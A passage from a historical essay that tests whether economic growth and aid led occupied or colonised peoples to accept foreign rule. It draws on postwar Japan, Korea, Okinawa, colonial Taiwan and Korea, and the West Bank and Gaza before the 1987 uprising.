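The protesters were angry mostly with the Japanese government. Chronicle (Levin)'s *Japanese Shout for More Food* (1946), a newspaper report from that week, lists some of their demands: immediate distribution of overdue rice, free food for schoolchildren, public control of food that the US Army had allocated, and a new government to replace "the reactionary Cabinet". They did not ask the Americans to leave, and many on the left still regarded the occupiers as a liberation army. A month earlier, a British correspondent cited in *Demonstrations In Tokyo* had judged that the Japanese government had largely caused the food problem itself.

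Ruling through a native cabinet greatly benefited the occupiers. SCAP gave the orders, but Japanese officials took the blame because they collected the rice and failed to deliver it. Germans had similarly blamed refugees and the black market.

MacArthur responded with a warning and food. On 20 May he condemned the "growing tendency toward mass violence" and said he would take the necessary steps if it continued, which shocked radicals who had counted on his sympathy. Food was harder to arrange because Japan's wartime victims were hungry too, and the Far Eastern Commission, the Allied body that set occupation policy, had decided in April that Japan should get no preference over them, except for imports essential to the safety of the occupation forces. The Americans used that exception. Finn puts the food supplied at 155,000 tons of cereals in March and April and about 600,000 tons, in rice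 equivalents, between May and September.

The 600,000 tons imported over five months came to only about 50 grams a day for each of Japan's roughly 75 million people. But farming families largely fed themselves. If half the population shared the imports, each person got a little over 100 grams a day, equal to about a third of the 297-gram daily ration that Japan Society's *Distributing Food Rations during the Occupation* records for that July. SCAP's historians later estimated that American food had saved 11 million people from starvation that year. They had reason to favor a large number, but the help was clearly substantial.

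Finn, who served in the occupation as a young officer and then as a diplomat, believes that American aid contributed much to the receptive Japanese attitude, and that inducements worked better than threats. He may be right about attitudes after 1946. It is hard to tell from the events of May 1946 which mattered more, because the warning, the grain and a new cabinet all came within a few weeks, much as concessions and threats came together in East Germany in 1953.

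Relief may have helped to end the food riots, but unrest continued. Once the cities had more to eat, workers organised over wages, and unions with more than two million members planned a general strike for 1 February 1947 to demand higher pay and the resignation of the prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru. MacArthur banned the strike the day before, which forced the unions to call it off.

Some Japanese writers claim that Yoshida used the protests to get food from the Americans. In their account, he delayed forming his cabinet in May 1946, telling associates that the Americans would send supplies once they saw red flags all over the country, and MacArthur then promised him that nobody would starve. Finn found nothing in American records to support this, though he thinks there may be some truth in it. If so, the relief was partly a result of unrest, and a simple comparison of food shipments with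 protests would be a misleading measure of how the food affected unrest.

### MacArthur's message to Congress

Three weeks after banning the general strike, MacArthur explained why he thought relief was necessary in a message of 20 February 1947, *In Support of Appropriations for Occupation Purposes*. The War Department had wanted his support for its request to Congress for occupation funds. He wrote that "starvation breeds mass unrest, disorder, and violence" and, worse, that it makes people easy prey to any ideology that comes with food. He also noted that his forces were already as small as was safe. The message does not contain the often-quoted demand that Congress give him bread or give him bullets. That slogan presumably arose because his argument implied that saving money on food might mean spending it on soldiers.

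In much of the message, MacArthur argued that the United States was obliged to feed the Japanese. The Allies still prevented Japan from trading freely, he said, so its people were effectively prisoners. American tribunals had executed Japanese officers for mistreating prisoners, including by starving them, and the United States could hardly justify those sentences if it let its own captives go hungry. Japan would owe the cost of the food, and he wanted to secure that debt with a first claim on every asset in the country. He assured Congress that with reasonable precautions taxpayers would not lose a dollar.

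This is a narrow theory of what relief can do. MacArthur expected food to prevent riots and keep people from turning to communism, but did not say that it would make them loyal. For lasting change he relied on the lesson of defeat, political reform, the good example of American soldiers and the spread of Christianity. (He put the number of Japanese Christians at over two million, several times the true figure, so his reports of Japanese opinion need some caution.)

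He also told Congress that military occupations work for a limited time and then deteriorate, as the population grows restive without freedom and the occupiers start to think of themselves as a master race. Food solves neither problem, and MacArthur was asking for relief money to keep order for a while. In the same message, he said he meant to recommend ending military controls as soon as civilian ones could safely replace them, but the occupation lasted another five years.

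### How much aid, and who paid

Between 1945 and 1952 the United States gave or lent Japan about $2.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of it came through GARIOA, the Army fund that also paid for food in western Germany. In repayment talks in the 1960s, the two governments agreed on a lower figure of about $2.0 billion, based on the goods that had actually arrived, or roughly $25 a head over nearly seven years. About $1.19 billion of the aid went on food and farm supplies, and $655 million on direct help for industry, such as raw materials, fuel and vehicles. Japan eventually repaid $490 million, about a quarter, so MacArthur's assurance to the taxpayer did not hold.

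The Japanese government had to pay for the occupation's buildings, services and local labour. Finn puts these costs at more than $4 billion, about twice what Japan received in aid. On those figures, Japan spent at least $2 billion more on the occupation than it received in aid, even before repaying any of that aid.

Comparing what Japan paid with what it received requires care, because converting yen into dollars during rapid inflation is guesswork and the two flows consisted of different things. Japan paid in yen for carpenters, maids, coal and requisitioned houses, and it received wheat, which it could not buy anywhere with yen. A country can lose money on such an exchange and still escape starvation because of it. But since the Japanese paid a large part of the cost of their own occupation, it would be wrong to say that the United States bought their compliance.

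Few Japanese could have known how much their government was paying for the occupation. The budget called these payments "war termination costs", and censorship discouraged criticism of the occupation. American grain, by contrast, reached people in their rations. Gratitude for aid depends on what people can see, and the grain was easier to see than the payments.

### Land reform

Land reform was the occupation's largest benefit to ordinary Japanese, and it cost American taxpayers almost nothing. Before the reform about 70 per cent of farmers rented some or all of their land, and rents took 50 to 70 per cent of the crop. In December 1945 MacArthur ordered the government to give those who farmed the land a fairer share of what it produced. His instructions from Washington had not mentioned land reform, although American specialists had been studying it for months. The Japanese parliament passed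 the main law in October 1946.

Williamson (1951), a former senior agricultural official at SCAP, describes the land reform in *Land Reform in Japan*. The government bought all farmland belonging to absentee landlords, and whatever resident landlords rented out beyond an average of about two and a half acres (more in Hokkaido). It paid mainly in 24-year bonds. It then sold each plot, normally to the tenant already farming it, who could take up to 24 years to pay. Elected commissions in more than 11,000 villages and towns handled the sales. At first, tenants held five of the ten seats on each commission, landlords held three, and farmers who owned their land held two.

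Inflation turned the forced sale of land into something close to confiscation. The law fixed prices using rents from 1938, and rice land cost an average of ¥3,040 an acre. In November 1946 a farmer had to sell the government about 14 bales of rice, at the official price of ¥220 a bale, to pay for an acre. By November 1949 the official price was ¥1,747, and he needed to sell fewer than two. The bonds that landlords received lost value at the same rate. By mid-1950 nearly 4.7 million acres had passed to new owners, and the share of farmland worked by tenants had fallen from 46 to 11 per cent.

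An occupier can therefore enrich many people without foreign money if it is willing to take wealth from a few. The Americans could do this more easily because they had no obligations to Japanese landlords. The tenants' gain did not depend on growth either. Ramseyer (2015) argues in *The Fable of Land Reform* that the reform did not raise farm productivity, but even if he is right, the former tenants owned their fields and no longer handed over half the harvest as rent.

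Yoshida wrote in his memoirs that the government would have been in serious trouble in May 1946 if farmers had joined the city crowds, and he credited land reform with calming the countryside. But the main land reform law came five months later, and no land changed hands under it until mid-1947. The promise of reform may have helped, but farmers also had less to protest about because they could sell their surplus rice on the black market at the prices the demonstrators were complaining about.

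The evidence for the reform's effect on later elections is better. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*, compared 6,408 villages, towns and cities in the general election of 1955. On average, 49 per cent of households in a locality had received land. Where the share was 24.5 percentage points higher, the two main conservative parties won about 1.5 points more of the vote and the Socialists about 1.5 points less, after allowing for how each place had voted in 1947. The Communist vote hardly differed.

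Places with many tenants may have been turning conservative for other reasons, so Chiang and colleagues also used geography. Flat land had encouraged tenancy and so led to more redistribution. If it affected votes only through the reform, comparing flatter and hillier places would isolate the reform's effect. For the average locality, this method implies a conservative gain of about 12 points, compared with about 3 under the first method, during a period when the conservative vote rose by 13. The smaller figure looks safer because plains also differ from mountains in their towns, roads and factories, and the controls for coasts, rivers and rainfall only partly account for those differences.

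Chiang and colleagues think the shift happened because owning land made people want stability, and so favour whoever was in power. Gratitude does not seem to explain it, because the Socialists had supported land reform and led the government for part of the time it was under way, yet did worse where more households had received land. The direct evidence for the stability explanation comes from surveys in Taiwan, which had a similar reform under an authoritarian government, and may not carry over to Japan. The explanation is still plausible, and close to the idea of opportunity cost, since a farmer with two acres of his own has more to lose from upheaval than a tenant does.

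None of this evidence measures acceptance of the Americans. By 1955 the occupation had been over for three years, and one of the two conservative parties wanted more independence from the United States.

### The reverse course and the Dodge Line

From about 1947, American priorities shifted from punishing and reforming Japan to rebuilding its economy. Historians call this the reverse course, though Finn notes that they disagree about how sharp the change was and what caused it. Washington wanted an ally against communism and was tired of paying for Japan's food. It dropped most of its plan to break up large companies. In July 1948 MacArthur had the Japanese government take away public employees' right to strike. These employees, who might have gained from a stronger economy, thus lost a right that the occupation had given them two or three years before.

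Recovery began with austerity. Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker, arrived in February 1949 with authority to end the inflation. Under his programme, known as the Dodge Line, the government balanced its budget, stopped the cheap lending that had driven up prices, cut subsidies and fixed the exchange rate at ¥360 to the dollar. Inflation soon subsided, but firms that had relied on cheap credit failed or shed workers, and the national railways dismissed nearly 100,000 people.

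That July the president of the railways was found dead on a track, and ten days later a driverless train killed six people at Mitaka station in Tokyo. In August someone removed part of the track near Matsukawa, in the north, and the derailment killed three crewmen. Prosecutors blamed Communists and union members, but the courts eventually acquitted all but one of the defendants in the two train cases, and what happened remains unclear.

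If people had tolerated the Americans because living standards were rising, the austerity programme should have ended that tolerance. An American had designed it, and many workers lost their jobs because of it. Yet they again directed their anger mainly at employers and Yoshida's government, and no armed resistance followed. Austerity was less hard on some other people. The food crisis had ended by 1948, stable prices helped people with savings or fixed pay, and farmers now owned their land.

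The Communist vote gives a rough measure of discontent through these years:

| Election | Communist vote | Seats | Material conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1946 | 3.8% | 5 | Food shortage close to its worst |
| April 1947 | 3.7% | 4 | Food still short, high inflation |
| January 1949 | 9.8% | 35 | Food crisis over, Dodge Line not yet begun |
| October 1952 | 2.6% | 0 | More than two years into the Korean War boom |

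The Communists did much better once most voters had enough to eat, so hunger evidently did not drive people to them. Their success in 1949 owed a lot to the collapse of the Socialists, whose coalition government had ended in a bribery scandal. The fall in Communist support by 1952 fits a material explanation better, but by then the party had turned to violence at Moscow's urging. The authorities had also removed its leaders from public life and forced more than 10,000 suspected sympathisers out of their jobs.

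The boom came from the Korean War. After June 1950 American forces bought trucks, cloth, cement and repairs in Japan, spending about $2.3 billion by the end of 1953, more than all the aid Japan received during the occupation. But the orders started only 22 months before the occupation ended. Finn recalls that in 1954 the Japanese were still struggling to get back to pre-war living standards, and that most Americans expected the country to need foreign help for years. For most of the occupation, then, the Japanese put up with foreign rulers while living worse than they had in the 1930s.

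Later prosperity did not make the American military popular either. On 1 May 1952, three days after Japan regained its independence, protesters against the treaty that let American bases stay fought police outside the Imperial Palace, and two people died. In 1960, after a decade of rapid growth, hundreds of thousands demonstrated against a revised version of the treaty and helped force the prime minister out. However, these protesters were opposing bases rather than foreign government, and they were free to demonstrate.

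### Southern Korea

American troops also occupied Korea south of the 38th parallel, under MacArthur's overall command, from September 1945 until August 1948. Korea had been a Japanese colony, so the Americans arrived as liberators, and they sent food there too. In 1946 MacArthur considered diverting 25,000 tons of wheat from Japan's allocation to Korea, which he called a "token shipment", because he feared that the left was exploiting the shortage. In June he reported that Koreans were pessimistic about talks on their independence but stayed quiet because their main interest was food, according to The Sunday Star's *Jap electorate takes center political line, MacArthur declares* (1946).

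He was wrong about how long that would last. Railway workers struck in late September, and on 1 October police fired on a crowd in Daegu. Revolt spread through the southern provinces over the following weeks. Crowds attacked police stations, county offices and landlords' houses. The Americans declared martial law in places and sent in troops. The fighting killed some 200 policemen and probably at least a thousand civilians.

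Food was part of the cause. The military government had freed the rice trade in 1945, but returned to compulsory collection after hoarding spread and prices soared. Policemen, many of whom had served the Japanese, took the rice from farmers. In Japan, too, police enforced rice quotas with help from American teams, and city-dwellers were very hungry, but the result was a march on the palace kitchens rather than attacks on police stations across the countryside. This comparison weakens the argument that relief failed only because the Americans sent too little food and collected the harvest too brutally.

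Edelstein attributes the difference between Japan and Korea to what each population wanted from the occupier. Japan was defeated and in ruins, and its people needed help to rebuild. Korea had suffered relatively little damage in the war, and Koreans wanted immediate independence. In December 1945 the Allies instead announced a trusteeship of up to five years, which caused an outcry. The form of government probably mattered too, because the Americans ruled southern Korea directly and had no Korean cabinet to take the blame.

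Land reform may have played some part too. The Japanese parliament passed its land reform law on 21 October 1946, while Korean villages were in revolt. In Korea the Americans waited until the spring of 1948 to sell formerly Japanese-owned land to tenants. Japanese tenants had not received any land by October 1946 either, but the new law provided for it, and they were about to elect the commissions that would distribute it.

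### Okinawa

American rule in Okinawa, the largest of the Ryukyu Islands in Japan's far south, lasted until May 1972. The battle there in 1945 had killed a large part of the civilian population. When the rest of Japan became independent in 1952, the peace treaty left the islands under American control with no date for their return. An American general held final authority, though Okinawans elected a legislature with limited powers.

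Okinawan incomes rose rapidly in the 1960s, thanks to spending around the bases, sugar exports, and aid from Washington and Tokyo, but the movement to rejoin Japan did not fade. It was already strong in 1951, when the islands were very poor and about 70 per cent of eligible voters signed a petition for return. Campaigners formed a permanent organisation in 1960. In November 1968, when Okinawans could elect their own chief executive for the first time, they chose Yara Chobyo, a former teacher who wanted immediate return, by about 237,000 votes to 206,000. His conservative opponent had warned that a hasty return would send islanders back to potatoes and bare feet, so the election came close to a direct test of whether people would put prosperity first.

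The test was imperfect because the 206,000 included people who wanted Okinawa to return to Japan, but more slowly, and because staying under American rule would not clearly have made Okinawans richer in the long run. Mainland Japan had grown so fast that Okinawan incomes were only about 60 per cent of the national average in 1972. An Okinawan in 1968 could be far better off than in 1950 and still feel poor compared with mainlanders, who could also vote in national elections.

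On the mainland the Americans had helped tenants become owners, but in Okinawa they provoked opposition by taking farms for airfields and camps, sometimes with armed soldiers and bulldozers. A proposal to pay for the land in lump sums, which owners saw as permanent loss, led to mass protests in 1956. Two years later the Americans dropped the idea and sharply raised the rents they paid. This quieted the dispute over the land but did not settle who should govern Okinawa. By the late 1960s, the use of the bases for the Vietnam War and crimes by soldiers whom Okinawan courts could not try had made that question more urgent.

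Okinawans almost never used violence against the Americans. The worst outbreak came on the night of 20 December 1970 in Koza, a town beside Kadena air base that depended largely on American customers. After an American driver hit a pedestrian, a crowd burned more than 70 cars belonging to Americans and broke into the base, but nobody was killed. By then the United States had agreed to return the islands to Japan.

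## Taiwan and Korea under Japanese rule: economic growth with different degrees of resistance

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945 and Korea from 1910 to 1945, after five years of holding Korea as a protectorate. Output per head grew in both colonies, but Koreans resisted more persistently, above all in 1919. Matsuzaki (2008) explains in *Placing the Colonial State in the Middle* that comparing two similar cases with different outcomes holds many of the likely causes constant. If growth under a foreign ruler were enough to produce acquiescence, the two colonies should have behaved much more alike.

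Taiwan and Korea were colonies rather than occupied territories in the strict sense, but Hechter's *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* (2013) treats colonial rule and occupation as legally distinct forms of government by people of another culture. Japanese rule lasted for decades, so any slow effect of growth had time to appear.

### Two growing economies

Cha and Kim (2011), in *Korea's first industrial revolution, 1911–1940*, estimate that Korean output per head grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or about 85 per cent in total between 1911–13 and 1938–40. The world average was under 1 per cent a year. Booth and Deng (2016), in *Japanese Colonialism in Comparative Perspective*, bring together figures for both colonies:

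| Measure | Taiwan | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per head, 1913–1929 | 54% | 30% |
| Growth in output per head, 1929–1940 | 0% | 45% |
| Consumer spending per head, early 1910s to late 1930s (yen, 1934–36 prices) | 90 to 119 | 60 to 89 |
| Rice eaten per head, 1910s to late 1930s | 134 to 92 kg | 106 to 96 kg |
| Deaths per 1,000 people, early 1910s to late 1930s | 26 to 20 | 34 to 23 |

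Korean rice consumption had fallen much further, to 77 kg, in the late 1920s. Farmers were growing more rice, but much of it went to Japan, and many Koreans lived on millet and barley instead. Historians long took this as evidence that the colony's growth had left Koreans hungrier.

Cha and Kim think the fall in rice consumption per head is a counting error. Korea had no modern census until 1925, and the earlier counts missed many people, which made consumption per head look higher in those years than it was. With corrected population figures, the downward trend disappears. The correction rests on the genealogies of four clans from the *yangban*, Korea's hereditary elite. The adult men of these clans made up fewer than one in a thousand of the country's adult men. The correction also assumes that the gap in survival between the elite and everyone else was the same before 1925 as afterwards.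 Even if Cha and Kim are right, rice per head showed no clear rise while output per head nearly doubled, although they estimate that food consumption as a whole grew by 1.4 per cent a year.

Rice consumption is an awkward measure of living standards because a farmer who sells his rice and eats sweet potatoes may be desperate or may be making a profit. In Taiwan, rice consumption fell by nearly a third while consumer spending rose by about the same proportion. Booth and Deng cite a change in relative prices, rather than growing poverty, as one explanation.

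The evidence on wages is mixed. Cha and Kim estimate that Korean real wages rose by 1.2 per cent a year, about half as fast as output per head. But Kimura (1993), in *Standards of Living in Colonial Korea*, finds that real wages in farming fell, as did farm households' incomes and the calories people got from staple foods. Kimura gives more weight to school enrolment, literacy and survival, which improved, and concludes that living standards rose. Jeong (2017), in *Korean Living Standards under Japanese Colonial Rule*, points out that the subject is still highly controversial in South Korea. Comparable wage figures for Taiwan are scarce, so consumer spending is a better basis for comparing the two colonies. It suggests that Koreans stayed poorer than Taiwanese throughout, but that their spending grew faster.

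### The record of resistance

Many Taiwanese resisted Japanese rule at first. After China lost a war and ceded the island, Japanese troops needed about five months in 1895 to conquer it, and guerrillas fought on until 1902. By the colonial government's count, its forces killed about 12,000 "bandits" in the last five years of that campaign, out of a population of some three million. In Korea, Japanese forces reported killing more than 17,000 guerrillas, mostly between 1907 and 1911, out of about 16 million people. Relative to population, the toll in Taiwan was three or four times as high. These counts reflect the army's ruthlessness as well as the strength of the resistance.

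The last large revolt by Taiwan's ethnic Chinese majority came in 1915 around Tapani, in the south, where rebels attacked police stations. Courts sentenced 866 people to death, though the government commuted most of the sentences. After that, most opposition stayed within the law. Between 1921 and 1934, campaigners petitioned the Japanese parliament fifteen times for an elected Taiwanese assembly, without success.

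The exception was the uprising at Wushe, in the central mountains. In October 1930 about 300 Seediq, one of the island's indigenous peoples, attacked a school sports day there and killed 134 Japanese. Japan sent troops and aircraft, and more than 600 Seediq died, many by suicide. The mountain peoples lived under a separate police administration, and for them economic development had often meant being ordered to haul timber for little pay. Their revolt is weak evidence of how people respond to prosperity, because they had hardly shared in it.

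The major challenge to Japanese rule in Korea came in 1919. Cumings (2021), in *Korea, A Unique Colony*, describes how thirty-three people petitioned for independence on 1 March and set off largely peaceful protests across the country. At least half a million Koreans, about one in 37, demonstrated in more than 600 places in March and April. The police could not cope, so Japan called in the army and navy. Japanese officials counted 553 deaths and over 12,000 arrests, while Korean nationalists put the figures at 7,500 deaths and 45,000 arrests.

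The protests came after several years of growth. On Cha and Kim's figures, output per head rose by more than a quarter between 1911 and 1918, although some of the numbers for that decade are extrapolations. Their figures also imply that prices rose by about half in 1918 alone. That would have helped farmers with rice to sell and hurt people who had to buy it. Some of the protesters may therefore have felt worse off, but their demand was for independence.

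Japan then relaxed its controls on speech and assembly, and Koreans used the new freedom to organise nationalist, socialist and communist groups. Student protests that began in Gwangju in 1929 spread to schools across the country. During the 1930s Korean guerrillas fought the Japanese in Manchuria, but no resistance inside Korea reached the scale of 1919. Taiwan's output per head stopped growing for most of the decade, but no wave of resistance followed. Resistance did not rise and fall with growth in either colony.

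### Hechter's theory

In *Alien Rule* (2013), Hechter argues that fair and effective government can make foreign rule legitimate. In his account, effectiveness depends on whether citizens have access to the expanding economy and whether the public goods suit their culture. A colony that got richer while its inhabitants were shut out of the gains would therefore not count as effectively governed, however fast it grew.

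*Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (Hechter, Matesan and Hale, 2009) applies the theory to the two colonies, dividing resistance into a demand for self-determination and a supply of people willing to take part. Fair and effective government should reduce the demand. The supply should grow when a foreign ruler strips local elites of their authority and gives them little reason to collaborate. A landlord or scholar who has lost his position has a grievance and followers, while one who could lose a government licence is more likely to discourage his tenants from taking part.

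A fair amount of evidence suggests that the colonial government was more effective in Taiwan than in Korea. Matsuzaki credits Taiwan's unusually disciplined and well-paid officials with eradicating plague, limiting cholera, and building roads, railways and schools. According to Booth and Deng, the colonial government spent 27 yen per head in Taiwan in 1929, compared with 11 in Korea. The government in Taiwan also gave cooperative local notables honours and licences to sell goods such as opium and salt. In Korea, Japanese officials displaced the *yangban* who had run the state. The *yangban* generally kept their land, so they lost office and rank more than wealth.

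But an effective government is also better at catching rebels. Taiwan Today, a Taiwanese government publication, attributes part of the decline in resistance to a land survey that gave officials detailed maps and lists of who was entitled to live in each village. The survey made taxation more orderly and property more secure, but also left guerrillas with fewer places to hide. It is hard to say whether the economic benefits or the tighter control did more to reduce resistance.

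Hechter, Matesan and Hale conclude that resistance was greatest in the early phases of Japanese rule, and weaker where elites had more opportunities and where government was fairer. They also set out to test effectiveness, but do not include it in these conclusions.

The finding about fairness may partly reverse cause and effect. Cumings says that Japan governed Korea harshly in the first decade of colonial rule, when even schoolteachers wore uniforms and carried swords, mainly because Koreans had resisted so strongly between 1905 and 1910. He quotes a colonial official who believed that Taiwan could be managed with incentives but Korea only with coercion. If Cumings is right, unfair government was at least partly a result of resistance, and comparing the two colonies will exaggerate how much fairness reduces resistance.

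The change of policy in 1919 is a slightly better test because it happened within one country. Korean national feeling persisted, but Japanese rule became somewhat less harsh and mass protest became rarer. But Japan also enlarged the police, and Koreans had seen what happened to the demonstrators.

### A country that already existed

Cumings's simpler explanation is that Korea had already been a country for centuries, with a central state, a common language and recognised borders. Educated Koreans thought themselves at least the equals of the Japanese, and Japan could not present itself as the creator of a modern nation. It replaced Korean officials with Japanese ones and eventually tried to replace the language. In his view, most Koreans always saw Japanese rule as illegitimate and humiliating.

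Taiwan had no such state to lose, since it had been a frontier of the Chinese empire and a separate province for only about a decade. Its settlers spoke different languages and had often fought one another, and China had ceded the island to Japan. An American traveller whom Cumings quotes reported in 1924 that if the Taiwanese thought about independence at all, they evidently regarded it as hopeless. Such acquiescence need not have come from prosperity.

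National identity, however, varies in degree and changes over time. Henry Em, in *Nationalism, Post-Nationalism, and Shin Ch'ae-ho*, argues that the Korean idea of the *minjok*, or nation, is a modern construct, and asks when peasants in a southern province came to think of themselves in those terms. Japanese rule may have helped to spread the national feeling that Cumings uses to explain resistance to it. But even without a concept of the nation, peasants knew that their king had gone and that the new policemen were Japanese, and by 1919 the demand for independence drew crowds in hundreds of places.

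The two explanations also overlap. The Korean elite had more authority to lose because it had run a Korean state, so Hechter's mechanism may be one of the ways prior statehood produced resistance. Two colonies are too few to separate the explanations properly. Prior statehood seems to better explain why so many Koreans wanted independence, while the treatment of elites helps explain who was available to lead them.

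Taiwan after 1945 gives Hechter some support, because sharing an ethnic background with the rulers did not make up for being governed badly. Crowds welcomed the Chinese troops who took over from Japan, but in February 1947 the island rose against the new government, which had given most senior posts to mainlanders and presided over steep inflation and considerable corruption. Government troops killed many thousands of people.

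### Who received the growth

Output per head includes what the colonisers earned, so it can rise much faster than the incomes of the people they rule. Non-Koreans, most of them Japanese, grew from about 1 per cent of Korea's population in 1910 to about 3 per cent in 1940. Suppose that their share of all income rose from 3 to 20 per cent (these shares are invented). If output per head rose from 100 to 185, average Korean income would rise from 98 to 153, a gain of 56 per cent instead of 85. Tenants and labourers could still have gained nothing, because this is an average for all Koreans.

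Japanese dominance of industry was extreme. Booth and Deng cite an estimate that Japanese interests owned 94 per cent of the paid-up capital in Korean factories in 1940, though one historian objects that this ignores joint ventures. Koreans were also a minority in higher education, making up only 1,337 of the 4,541 students in Korea's colleges in 1943.

Unequal access to the gains cannot easily explain the difference in resistance, because in some respects Taiwan was not much more open than Korea. Until 1924 Taiwanese could not set up a corporation without Japanese participation, and few could go beyond primary school. Nor did Japan treat Taiwan more generously overall. From about 1909 Taiwan usually ran a trade surplus that paid for remittances to Japan, while Korea received subsidies and investment from Japan for most of the period. Korea nevertheless resisted more, the opposite of what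 we would expect if outside money bought acquiescence.

Growth alone therefore explains little of the difference in resistance between Taiwan and Korea. How its benefits were distributed may explain more, but mainly through what particular groups stood to keep or lose. Cumings describes leading Korean businessmen who worked with the big Japanese conglomerates in the 1930s and profited from the war. They were under heavy pressure as well as tempted by the money, and many of them would have been natural leaders of a moderate independence movement. Their cooperation did not end the resistance, which communists were already leading by then. These communists had gone to prison for the cause and had a following among students, workers and peasants.

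## The West Bank and Gaza since 1967: rising incomes and later revolt

In the war of June 1967 Israel captured the West Bank from Jordan and the Gaza Strip from Egypt. The Palestinians living there grew much richer over the next fifteen years, and mass resistance was rare. But they revolted in December 1987 and again in 2000. Germans and Japanese had acquiesced to occupation while they were still poor, so prosperity could not have been the original cause of their acquiescence. The Palestinian territories are a better test of whether prosperity can hold off a revolt, because there it came before the revolts.

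### Open bridges and jobs in Israel

Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister from 1967 to 1974, wanted Palestinians to notice the occupation as little as possible. Under his "open bridges" policy they could still cross the Jordan River to sell crops, study and visit relatives, although Israel and Jordan were formally at war. He also let them take jobs inside Israel. Some Israelis objected that this would make attacks easier. According to *Employment Restrictions and Political Violence in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (Miaari, Zussman and Zussman, 2012), supporters of the policy answered that higher incomes would weaken resistance and that workers would stay out of trouble for fear of losing their jobs. The policy therefore relied on both opportunity cost and dependence.

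By 1993 incomes were about three times their level of 25 years earlier, according to the World Bank's *Developing the Occupied Territories* (1993). Most of the gain came in the 1970s, when the territories were among the ten fastest-growing economies in the world. Before the war nobody from the territories had worked in Israel. By 1975 about 66,000 Palestinians did, and by 1987 about 109,000, who made up 35 per cent of employed people in the West Bank and 45 per cent in Gaza. Most did unskilled or semi-skilled work, above all in construction, so the World Bank thinks the poor almost certainly shared in the gains. Its figures for household goods support this:

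| Share of households with | West Bank | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Running water, 1974 to 1992 | 24% to 79% | 3% to 95% (refugee camps) |
| Electricity, 1974 to 1992 | 46% to 75% | 14% to 100% (refugee camps) |
| A television, 1972 to 1992 | 10% to 89% | 8% to 91% |
| A car, 1972 to 1992 | 2% to 16% | 2% to 17% |

Child mortality fell by more than two-thirds between 1970 and 1990, though estimates vary. By 1990, about 45 of every 1,000 babies in Gaza, and 40 to 45 in the West Bank, died before their first birthday. Most of these data come from Israeli official sources, and there had been no census since 1967, so the World Bank treats its conclusions as indicative only. However, the improvement is too large for errors in the data to explain.

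It is less clear how much credit Israel deserved for the rise in incomes. In the 1970s income per head in the West Bank and Gaza grew more than twice as fast as in Israel, but only slightly faster than in Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The oil boom created jobs in the Gulf states for skilled Palestinians, who sent money home. Many families would probably have grown richer under Jordanian or Egyptian rule too.

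### Growth without much industry

Arnon and Gottlieb (1993) found in *An Economic Analysis of the Palestinian Economy* that work in Israel drove the rise in living standards until 1987, while output inside the territories grew less. Industry made up 7 per cent of output in the West Bank and 10 per cent in Gaza. The share was over three times as high in Mauritius, which had almost the same income per head. Palestinians saved and invested a great deal, but mostly in houses. Investment in machinery in the West Bank fell from 12 per cent of output in 1970 to 4 per cent after 1975.

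The World Bank gives several reasons. A house was a safer investment than a machine when nobody knew who would govern the territory in ten years. Until 1992, Palestinians had trouble getting permits for factories that might compete with Israeli firms. Israeli goods entered the territories freely, but Israel restricted Palestinian farm produce. Public investment was below 3 per cent of output, and roads, water and power were worse than in other places with similar incomes. Taxes worth about 8 per cent of output went to the Israeli treasury in 1991. Israel provided services in return, but the largest item in its own estimates, at 20 per cent of output, was defence and security, which few Palestinians would have considered a service.

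The political economist Sara Roy called the result in Gaza "de-development", meaning that Israeli policy had removed the economy's ability to grow on its own even as wages rose. Defenders of the policy point to the higher wages, running water and lower child mortality. Both accounts could fit the same family, which owned a car and a television because the father worked on a building site near Tel Aviv, but had no hope of finding his son a decent job in Gaza.

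Hechter argues that foreign rulers become acceptable by governing fairly and effectively. By that standard, Israel did well in one respect, because ordinary Palestinians had access to an expanding economy. But it provided public goods poorly, and Palestinians could not vote for the government that taxed them.

### The uprising of 1987 and the theory of disappointed expectations

On 8 December 1987 an Israeli army lorry hit vehicles carrying Palestinian workers home to Gaza from their jobs in Israel, killing four. A rumour spread that the driver had done it in revenge for the killing of an Israeli two days before. Protests began in the Jabalya refugee camp and soon reached the West Bank. In this uprising, the first intifada, people threw stones, shut their shops, refused to pay taxes and boycotted Israeli goods. By the autumn of 1993 Israeli forces had killed about a thousand Palestinians,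 and Palestinians had killed more than a hundred Israelis.

One explanation comes from James Davies, an American political scientist, who argued in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. People come to expect further gains, and judge their lives against that expectation rather than the past. Suppose a man's income grows by 5 per cent a year for ten years, from 100 to 163, then stays flat for seven. If he expected the same growth to continue, he now has 29 per cent less than the 229 he expected, even though he is 63 per cent better off than when he started.

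Growth in the West Bank and Gaza stalled in the early 1980s, and income per head in 1990–91 was barely higher than ten years before. Educated Palestinians suffered most, because the Gulf states were hiring fewer of them and Israeli employers mainly wanted labourers. In the early 1980s men with 13 to 15 years of schooling earned about 15 per cent more a day than less educated men, but by 1987 this advantage had gone.

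The timing does not fit well, though, because there was no sharp reversal in 1987. Employment in Israel was at a record level that year, and the World Bank's figures suggest that income per head in Gaza, where the revolt began, had briefly regained its 1979 peak. The real decline came afterwards, partly because of the strikes and curfews. Growth had also slowed by about as much in the neighbouring Arab countries. A looser version of the theory, in which years of stagnation gradually embittered the young, remains plausible, but it is difficult to test because it does not predict when a revolt should come.

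Another possibility is that growth only delayed the revolt and never won Palestinians' consent. In April 1976, with the economy booming, West Bank voters elected mayors who supported the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in most of the large towns. These voters plainly did not accept Israeli rule, but mass revolt did not begin for more than another decade. Jobs may have helped delay it, but so may the army, which had crushed armed groups in Gaza in the early 1970s, and the absence of the PLO's leaders, who were abroad.

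During the uprising, dependence on Israeli wages seems to have limited how people resisted more than whether they did. Hours worked fell by about a fifth, but tens of thousands of people kept commuting to Israel between strike days. They could not afford to stop, and the leaders of the uprising did not insist that they stop completely.

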